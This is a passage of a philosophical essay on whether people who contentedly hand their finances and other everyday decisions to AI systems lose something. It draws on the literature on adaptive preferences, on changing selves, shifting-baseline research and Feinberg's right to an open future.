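Ben's missing knowledge is harder to supply, because he has forgotten what it was like to be good with money and reading about it wouldn't bring that back. Many theorists also ask what an informed version of a person would want for the actual person. An informed Ben, who vividly remembered being competent, would know that the actual Ben would face six months of mistakes if he took over his finances again. The informed Ben might advise him to leave things as they are and still regret having let his skills lapse.

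An objective-list theorist's verdict depends on whether the list describes autonomy as being able to run one's life or as actually running it. On the first reading, which the emphasis on capabilities in Nussbaum's list suggests, Ana has lost almost nothing and Ben a good deal. On the second, Ana has lost something too, though she still makes one large decision a year. Other items on the list may also matter, since Carla lacks some important knowledge about her own life and Ben's free evenings may have brought him closer to his friends. The theorist can say that each has lost something without deciding whose life is worse overall.

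### Whether adaptation explains anything

None of these verdicts depends on whether the wish to delegate is adaptive, and Dale Dorsey would think none should. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2017) notes that many philosophers treat adaptive preferences as exceptions to the rule that people's preferences matter to morality, justice and their own good, and adjust their theories accordingly. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but claims that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

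Whether a preference is adaptive doesn't settle whether the person is worse off. Suppose a village has no school, and one girl gives up wanting to go to school because she can't. Her neighbor has never wanted to go, and still wouldn't if there were a school next door. Only the first girl has an adaptive preference, but neither can read, and anyone who thinks illiteracy makes a life worse will think so in both cases. A man who can't afford to live by the sea may also adapt, by coming to love the hills, but few people would think this needs a remedy.

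Ben could likewise have a twin who always hated making decisions and gave them up at the first opportunity. The twin's preference isn't adaptive. But if being out of practice is a loss, and the twin is as out of practice as Ben, then both have lost something. Carla's problem is that a company manipulated her, which would be objectionable even if her preferences weren't adaptive.

Dorsey's argument seems right about what makes a life worse, though adaptation can still make a person's contentment weaker evidence of how well his life is going. But Ben once cared about deciding and his twin never did, and the argument doesn't remove that difference. If a person's past wishes bear on how well his life is going, Ben may have lost something that his twin has not.

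### Baber's defense of preference satisfaction

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), H. E. Baber thinks philosophers often see adaptive preferences where there aren't any because they confuse desire with preference. They treat a desire as a felt craving, which can fade. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, after deliberation and with the relevant information, and it can persist when the craving has gone. Baber, who is on a diet, no longer craves bread and cheese. But she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers them to tofu.

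The fox also preferred grapes all along, on her account, since he would have jumped for them as soon as he could reach them. Baber gives his ranking, from best to worst:

1. Grapes, and no frustration
2. No grapes, and no frustration
3. No grapes, and frustration

By persuading himself that the grapes were sour, the fox moved from the bottom of this ranking to the middle, which was the best he could do, though he would still have been better off with the grapes. Baber uses the ranking to explain why improving one's life is better than adjusting to it, other things being equal. Both remove the frustration, but only improvement also gives the person what they prefer.

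Baber reads Nussbaum's examples in the same way. Jayamma, who hauls bricks in India for very low pay, doesn't waste energy getting upset about it. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma lacks a sense that she is being wronged, while Baber thinks she has looked at how things go for women like her and sensibly concluded that complaining won't help. On Baber's reading, Jayamma would still take a better job if someone offered it.

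Baber judges what people prefer by what they do when a better option comes within reach. Her example of people whose preferences really changed is the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. They didn't jump at the chance to escape. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said her values had changed.

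Contented delegators seem closer to the hostages than to Jayamma, because they have had a way out all along and haven't used it. But what Ben passes up is a package. To manage his own money he would have to accept months of tedious mistakes. His ranking might be:

1. Deciding for himself, with his old skill and little effort
2. Letting the AI system decide
3. Deciding for himself, badly and with a lot of effort

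If so, he is like Baber in the supermarket. He is right to delegate for now, since the best option isn't available, but he would be better off if someone built a system that did the tedious parts and left him with real choices. If he turned down that system too, his preference would really have changed, and on Baber's theory he would lack nothing. A company could test this fairly cheaply by offering him the system, though it would have to give him long enough to get used to choosing again.

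Carla's case is simpler because she doesn't know that she has the chance to choose, so she hasn't turned it down. She may prefer something that has never occurred to her, like the person in another of Baber's examples who picks Spanish classes because she has never heard of Sanskrit.

Some consequences of the theory are harder to accept. Baber holds that autonomy and rationality are valuable only so far as they help people get what they prefer. On that view, Ana's yearly review does nothing for her well-being unless it leads to better decisions or she prefers to have it. Baber even suggests that deceiving oneself may be a better strategy than deliberately changing one's wants, since it takes less work. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explores another difficulty, which is that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference itself.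 Zinke thinks changing the preference is sometimes morally right, but that is also what Carla's company did.

Baber can object to the company as long as Carla would still want to choose for herself if she knew everything. If the company has changed that informed preference, Baber can appeal only to what Carla used to prefer or to other things Carla prefers now.

### Joining political and well-being accounts

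Philosophers also disagree about adaptive preferences because they use the idea for different purposes. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes accounts that belong to a theory of well-being from political accounts, which people use to try to reduce oppression. The political accounts tend to be less developed, which leaves them open to theoretical criticism. Terlazzo proposes strengthening them with elements of the well-being accounts, and then uses the political project to show where the well-being accounts fall short.

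We need both a political account and an account of well-being to assess contented delegators. With only a political account, we would overlook Ben, since nobody oppresses him. With only an account of well-being, we could find the same shortfall in Ben and Carla and overlook that Carla's company may have done the same thing to a million other customers.

In later work, Terlazzo argues that once a person has adapted, what she now prefers can be better for her than the alternatives, even though a different path might have been better for her at the start. That fits Ben fairly well. It also raises the question of whether the preferences he had before he adapted should still count.

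### The earlier Ben and the later Ben

Ben used to like making his own decisions and no longer does. If only his present wishes count, he has lost nothing. Some past wishes don't deserve any weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he dreads roller coasters by then, his childhood wish gives him no reason to ride one.

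Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates, which he plans to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. Many readers feel that she owes something to the young man who made her promise, though he now exists only as a middle-aged landowner who has changed his mind.

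Parfit also pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to only if he still feels like it then. The Russian's wish isn't like that, since he meant it to apply when he no longer shared it. When Ben enjoyed comparing insurance policies, he probably wanted to go on doing so only for as long as he enjoyed it. If that was all he wanted, he has lost nothing by his earlier standards either. But he may also have wanted to remain the sort of man who runs his own life, even if he lost interest in doing so.

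A compromise is to give some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. Pettigrew (2018) defends this approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* for decisions that will change what a person values, such as whether to adopt a child. He treats the person as a collective of these selves. In *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, an article for the London School of Economics, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among colleagues. The head may favor her own projects a little, but she also has obligations to the others.

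Pettigrew's theory is about how to choose, but the same arithmetic can serve to compare lives. Suppose the earlier Ben would score a life of running his own affairs at 9 and a life of delegation at 5, while the later Ben would score them at 4 and 6. If w is the weight on the earlier Ben, the value of each life is

w × earlier score + (1 − w) × later score

| Weight on the earlier Ben | Running his own affairs | Delegating |
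|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 1/3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Ben is worse off delegating if his earlier self gets more than a third of the weight, and better off if it gets less. We can't work out the right weight from these figures. Weighting each self by how long it lasted has an odd result, though it may seem fair. If for 20 years Ben valued making his own decisions, delegation would count as a loss until he had been delegating for 40 years and as a gain after that, although nothing about his days had changed.

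The scores also have to mean the same thing to both selves. If the later Ben simply avoids strong opinions, so that his two-point gap reflects as strong a preference as a four-point gap would have before, the tie moves from a third to a half.

Krister Bykvist posed a related puzzle in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) about someone who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. Ben has the opposite problem, because he prefers whichever arrangement he is living in. He is glad that he stopped deciding, but he would also have been glad to continue.

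One could then compare how good each life seems to the self who lives it. In the invented scores, the earlier Ben gives his life 9 and the later Ben gives his 6, so Ben is three points worse off after drifting, even though he would not go back. This is probably the most sympathetic way to describe his loss, since neither self has to judge a life he doesn't care for. But it depends even more on the two selves' scores being comparable. If an interviewer asked Ben to rate his life once before he drifted and once after, he might well use the scale differently the second time.

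The remaining option is to judge both selves by a standard outside them. Objective-list theorists do this, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give each Ben. But they have to defend the list, and the later Ben would ask why autonomy is on it when he does well without it.

### People who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed to decide which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, he argued, it is the better pleasure. If a pig disagrees with Socrates, that is because pigs "only know their own side of the question."

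Ana, Ben and Carla all know both lives and prefer delegation. If everyone who knew both agreed with them, Mill would seem to have to accept that delegation is better. But he didn't trust people who had lost the capacity for nobler feelings to compare the two kinds of pleasure. He called that capacity "a very tender plant" and thought it could die simply because a person's work and company gave her no chance to use it.

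On these grounds, Mill could disqualify Ben, who is out of practice and may no longer be able to enjoy deciding. Disqualifying everyone who chooses delegation would be unfair, because the remaining judges could then only favor deciding for oneself. Ana is a better judge than Ben because she has kept her skills.

A larger vote wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose 100 people have tried both delegating and managing alone, 80 of them now delegate, and everyone prefers what they are doing. Delegation wins by 80 to 20. Then an outage forces 50 of the delegators to manage alone for so long that they come to like it. Now managing alone wins by 70 to 30, although neither way of life has become better or worse. If people adapt to whatever they do, a poll of experienced judges mostly measures how many people live each way.

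In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul explains why having an experience can make someone a less reliable judge of it. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful and no human could understand. They know more about it than she does, but becoming vampires has also changed what they care about. Having a child is Paul's main example from real life.

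Delegating to an AI system usually starts small. Ben knew what it would be like to let the system pay his bills for a month, but he couldn't foresee who he would be after hundreds of such steps.

Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar difficulty in 2019 about nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. People often defend a nudge by saying that those it steers approve of it afterward, but Pettigrew explains that someone may approve only because the nudge led her to an experience that changed her values. Carla might be grateful to her company only because her values changed in this way. Pettigrew looks for a better test in his own theory, in which a person's earlier values would still have some weight.

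Begon's *Disability, rationality, and justice* considers disabled people who reject the common assumption that their disabilities make their lives worse. Those who became disabled as adults have lived with and without a disability. Dismissing such people's testimony as mere adaptation would do them a serious injustice, but people also routinely adapt to bad treatment and say they are satisfied.

This suspicion applies less to people who prefer a life they aren't living, because being used to their own life can't explain that preference. Researchers could therefore look for people who went back to running their own affairs and miss the AI system, or who still delegate and wish they had never started. Contented delegators can't provide that kind of evidence, but they can give reasons they would have accepted before they delegated, such as Ben's wish to see more of his friends.

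### The reversal test

People who worry about delegation may simply be attached to the way things are. Such attachment is common. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already plugged into Nozick's experience machine, and nearly half said they would rather stay than return to a real life they knew nothing about.

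Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), with human intelligence as their main example. They ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present amount is the best one. She may have a good answer, such as the burden or risk of any change. If she has none, there is reason to suspect she just prefers what she is used to.

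Anyone who thinks it would be bad for people to decide fewer of their own affairs should consider whether it would be good for them to decide more. British households, for example, couldn't choose their electricity supplier until the late 1990s. Few people would say their parents' lives lacked something important because they never compared tariffs, so it is hard to argue that Ben loses much when a machine compares them for him.

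The test gives a different result for larger matters. In many times and places, parents chose their children's trades and spouses. Most people who now make these choices themselves think the change was a gain, and not only because they choose better than their parents would have. A critic who says it would be a loss to hand such choices to an AI system can therefore pass the test, because she also thinks people were right to want to make them in the first place.

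The test also applies to Ben, who doesn't want to make more decisions than he does now. If he also doesn't want to make fewer, and would be horrified to let the system choose his friends, he should be able to explain why he has handed over exactly the right amount. He arrived at that amount by accident during a busy month, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were right.

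## People who grow up without running their own affairs

Ben can at least remember comparing insurance policies himself, even if he remembers it wrongly. Dev has no such memories, because an AI system handled these things throughout his childhood. If his friends grew up the same way, nothing in his daily life would suggest that people had ever lived differently.

### How the idea of normal can slip

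In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues measured losses against the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation started work there were fewer fish, and the lower number became the new baseline. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome." Fishers can make the same mistake. In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common.

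The same thing could happen to agency. Suppose people in one generation settle 100 everyday matters for themselves, and each later generation settles 20 percent fewer than the one before.

| Generation | Matters people settle themselves | Fall since the previous generation | Fall since the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | – | – |
| Second | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 64 | 20% | 36% |
| Fourth | 51 | 20% | 49% |

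If each generation runs a fifth less of its own affairs than the one before, parents who compare their children's lives with their own youth see only that fifth. By the fourth generation the total fall is about half, but hardly anyone alive remembers how much the first generation did for itself.

This explains how a large change could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the change is bad. The same figures could describe a decline in washing clothes by hand, which few people would consider a loss. Baselines can also rise, making past gains easy to overlook. Until the 1970s, many banks wouldn't lend to a woman unless a man guaranteed the loan, and a woman who has always been able to get her own mortgage may underestimate how much her grandmother's generation gained.

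The psychologist Peter Kahn studies a version of the problem that begins in childhood, which he calls environmental generational amnesia. *Environmental Amnesia* (Kahn, 2015) describes interviews from a 1995 study of 72 Black children in inner-city Houston, then one of the most polluted cities in the country. Two-thirds of the children knew about air and water pollution, but only one-third thought Houston had any. Kahn thinks this is because they had little experience of anywhere cleaner. That is plausible, but the children may have learned what pollution was without learning which cities had it. Interviews with children who had moved to Houston from cleaner places would have helped to settle this.

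Kahn and Pauly also differ on how easily people can correct a baseline. In a 2026 piece collected in Nature and Health's *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, Kahn argues that historical records can correct the kind of baseline Pauly describes, whereas ideas of normality formed in early childhood are much harder to change. Some evidence supports Pauly. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 people who worked or volunteered in bird conservation in England. Those with less experience did not differ significantly from those with more in their ideas about how common six species were, had been or should be. In an earlier study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) did find signs of the syndrome among the public. Bird counts may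 protect conservationists from it, but nobody keeps a similar count of the decisions people make for themselves.

The broadest evidence is *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), a review of 73 studies of how people of different ages see their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 comparisons that pointed clearly in one direction. But Soga and Gaston counted each comparison equally, however small the difference, and researchers may have left some null results unpublished. Every study also questioned people of different ages at one point in time, so the older ones may just have remembered the past as better than it was. Protzko and Schooler (2019) found something similar with reading. Well-read American adults were especially likely to think that children today enjoy reading less than children used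 to.

Old documents don't depend on fading memories, but their writers also judged conditions against a baseline. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared Chinese records of wet and dry years in the Yellow River basin between 1470 and 1900 with evidence from tree rings. The two agreed slightly better when the researchers judged each year against a period of roughly a generation instead of all four centuries. Over the whole period, the best comparison length raised the correlation only from 0.19 to about 0.20, though it helped more within some two-century stretches.

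If the effect is real, questionnaires that ask people how much control they have could mislead anyone trying to track agency. Dev might sincerely say that he has a great deal of control over his life because he is comparing himself with his friends. Asking whether he has ever chosen a bank or disputed a bill would be more informative.

### Whether children already do less for themselves

A difference between young and old people can have three sources. People change as they get older (an age effect), events change everyone at once (a period effect), and people who grew up at different times may stay different for life (a cohort effect). The three are hard to separate because

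birth year = survey year − age

so anyone who knows two of these also knows the third. Comparing children of the same age in different years at least rules out age.

Some of the longest records of this kind concern whether children may go out alone. *Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2012) compares English surveys from 1971, 1990 and 2010. Travelwest's *Further evidence of declining independent mobility among children in England* summarizes the results for trips home from school. A later report, *Children's independent mobility: an international comparison*, covers other trips, and *Independent mobility in relation to weekday and weekend physical activity in children* collects figures from other British research.

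| Children in England or the UK | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Primary pupils whose parents let them go home from school alone | 86% (1971) | 25% (2010) |
| Under-10s allowed to walk alone to places other than school | 55% (1971) | Almost none (2010) |
| Children aged 10 to 11 going to school unaccompanied | 94% (1970) | 47% (1998) |
| Children who went to school alone at 10 to 11 | About 40% (born 1932–41) | 9% (born 1990–91) |

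The percentages depend heavily on how the question was worded. The share of children who went to school alone is unlikely to have risen from 40 percent in the 1940s to 94 percent in 1970, so "alone" probably excluded walking with friends while "unaccompanied" included it. But all four measures fell substantially.

The first row also shows how a baseline might shift. In 1990 the figure was 35 percent. By 2010, a parent who was at primary school in 1990 would have seen it fall by less than a third, while a grandparent who remembered 1971 would have seen it fall by 71 percent.

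Parents made these rules, so the surveys show that children had less freedom, not that they wanted less. Nuffield Foundation's *Worried parents are restricting children's freedom* reports that fear of traffic was the main reason for restrictions across 16 countries. The decline wasn't inevitable. According to Rethinking Childhood's *German children enjoy far more everyday freedom than their English peers* (2013), three-quarters of German primary pupils could walk to school alone, compared with a quarter of English ones. Each survey covered a new group of children, so the results can't show whether those with less freedom grew up to want less control.

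Psychologists have also tracked locus of control, which is internal when people think they control what happens to them and external when they think outside forces do. *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) combined American studies from 1960 to 2002 and found that college students and children had both become more external, by about 0.8 standard deviations. The average student in 2002 was more external than about 80 percent of students in the early 1960s. But *Rethinking "Generation Me"*, an analysis of 477,380 American high-school seniors, found little meaningful change in locus of control between 1976 and 2006.

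Both compared people of similar ages, so growing older can't explain the disagreement. Much of the change may have happened before 1976, or the two sets of questions may have measured different things. In any case, believing that one lacks control is different from not wanting it. Someone can feel they have little control over their life and hate it, while Dev may feel in charge because whatever he asks for gets done.

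Children's use of AI is too new for comparisons between generations. In a Pew Research Center survey from the fall of 2025, 64 percent of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Pew reported in 2026 that 54 percent had used them for help with schoolwork and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. These teenagers mostly ask for information and help with assignments, and their parents still deal with the bank and the dentist, so they aren't growing up like Dev. Adults have taken up chatbots too, so the teenagers' use may largely be a period effect.

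### What each theory implies about Dev

Elster's theory hardly applies to Dev, who never wanted to manage his own money and so had no wish to give up. Colburn's idea of covert influence doesn't fit him well either. Dev can know that he delegates because he grew up that way and still keep doing it, much as people can know they like a food because they ate it as children and still like it. Asking what he would have wanted without the system doesn't help, because he would have had a different childhood and might have become a very different man.

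Sen's broader idea of adaptation covers Dev, because it includes what Nussbaum calls "lifelong habituation." She thinks most of the interesting cases involving women are like this. She quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that men wanted willing obedience from women and "turned the whole force of education" to getting it. Dev's parents had no such purpose and probably just wanted quieter evenings. That makes them less blameworthy, but Dev still hasn't learned to manage money, though he was born able to learn. If Ben needs six months to recover his skills, Dev might need two years to acquire them.

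Nussbaum also discusses a test from Richard Brandt, who called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, careful reflection on the facts. Brandt was suspicious of aversions that people absorb from their culture without trying the thing themselves, such as a distaste for collecting garbage. Dev may dread choosing a mortgage only because everyone he knows does, and the dread might fade if he tried it. But Nussbaum objects that Brandt's method would also remove attitudes worth keeping, such as an aversion to cruelty, if children have to learn those from other people too. A girl whose parents never accept help may grow up with a horror of asking for it. She didn't choose her attitude either, so Dev's preference can't be defective merely because he grew up without an alternative.

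Christman's 1991 test has trouble with any preference that forms in early childhood, since no four-year-old can reflect on how her wants develop. His later test suits Dev better. Dev passes if he can think critically about how he came to live as he does and wouldn't reject it after doing so. His ability to do this may depend on parts of his childhood unrelated to paperwork. He may reflect as well as Ana does if he argued with his teachers and quarreled with his parents about politics, but he may never have learned how if he also asked the system what to think about such matters.

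Oshana would ignore this history and look at how much power Dev has now. If the company doubled its price, he would have to pay, find another system or ask someone to teach him. She would judge a 50-year-old man the same way if he had once run all his own affairs but no longer could. Westlund would ask whether Dev feels he should answer for the arrangement when a friend questions it. He might, but his only honest answer may be that he has never tried anything else.

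The theories of well-being disagree more sharply about Dev than about Ben. A hedonist sees no loss if Dev enjoys life as much as he otherwise would. On a theory of actual desires, he seems even better placed than Ben, because there was no earlier Dev who liked deciding and whose wishes might still count. An informed-desire theorist would ask what Dev would want if he knew what it was like to run his own life, but he could only learn that by doing it for years, which might change what he cares about. An objective-list theorist who values autonomy can say that Dev is missing something important even though he never had it, like the girl in the village without a school who never wanted to learn to read.

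Dev might point to Ana, who has lived both ways and prefers to delegate. Her preference is better evidence than his, but it is for delegating when she knows she could stop within a week. Her experience doesn't show how good delegation is for someone who can't stop.

### The right to an open future

Dev's case differs from the other three because adults made the important decisions while he was a child. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future," Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A two-month-old can't use her right to walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated it. In the same way, parents can violate a child's future right to choose how to live by closing off choices before she is old enough to make them.

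Feinberg applied this to a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. He worried about any education that prepares a child for only one way of life. Dev's parents didn't commit him to farming or to a religion, and his system may have given him more options than most children have. He could apply to a university in Korea without filling in a form or speaking Korean. If an open future just means having as many options as possible, his parents did well.

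But that can't be the right standard because, as Claudia Mills objected in 2003, nobody can keep every option open. A child who practices the violin for four hours a day gives up the chance to be a gymnast, and one who samples twenty activities may never get good at any. A more modest version of the right would require parents to leave a child able to question the life they gave her and to change it. A young violinist or an Amish farmer can have that ability. Dev may have less of it than either, despite his many options, because he has had so little practice choosing among them.

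Feinberg also noticed that parents are supposed to prepare a child for a life that will suit the adult she becomes, but they help determine who that adult is. His answer was that children help shape themselves from early on, and do more of it as they grow. A system that settles everything for a child could take over some of that shaping. Dev's parents could have prevented this without teaching him about insurance, by keeping the system out of the way and letting him waste his allowance, choose the wrong subject at school and plan a disappointing birthday.

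The right does little for Dev once he is grown up. Nussbaum accepts that governments may require children to do things that adults should be free not to do, because practice in childhood often produces adult abilities. Schools could therefore make students run a budget without AI. Making a contented man of 30 do the same would be plain paternalism, although he could reasonably ask for free lessons.

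### Why deciding is different from riding a horse

Every generation stops learning some skills that its grandparents thought essential. Hardly anyone now pities people who can't ride a horse, and Dev's grandchildren may find it odd that people once pitied him.

One difference is that a car replaces the horse but leaves the driver to choose where to go, while a system that also chose Dev's destinations would replace the driver. A society can also preserve the skill of riding by having a few people learn it, but a few people who know what they want from their own lives can't know what Dev wants from his.

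People also need judgment to decide which skills to give up. Someone who can't ride can still weigh up whether riding lessons would be worth the trouble, but if Dev's judgment is poor, he will be bad at deciding whether to improve it.

These replies help critics of delegation less than they might hope. Comparing electricity tariffs is much more like riding a horse than like choosing a career, and practice at comparing tariffs may do little to prepare someone to choose a career. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that people who practiced a task such as estimating the areas of rectangles often improved much less at similar tasks. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2017) concluded that learning chess or music does little for people's other abilities. If decisions work the same way, Tocqueville was wrong to put so much trust in small ones, and Dev could leave his bills to the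 system for life without harm. He would still need to practice larger decisions, such as what work to do and whom to live with, and people get few chances to make those.

Dev could answer that a good enough system would detect when his judgment was weakening and prompt him to practice. That would help if the system were honest and its makers wanted him to need it less, but he would have to judge whether both were true.
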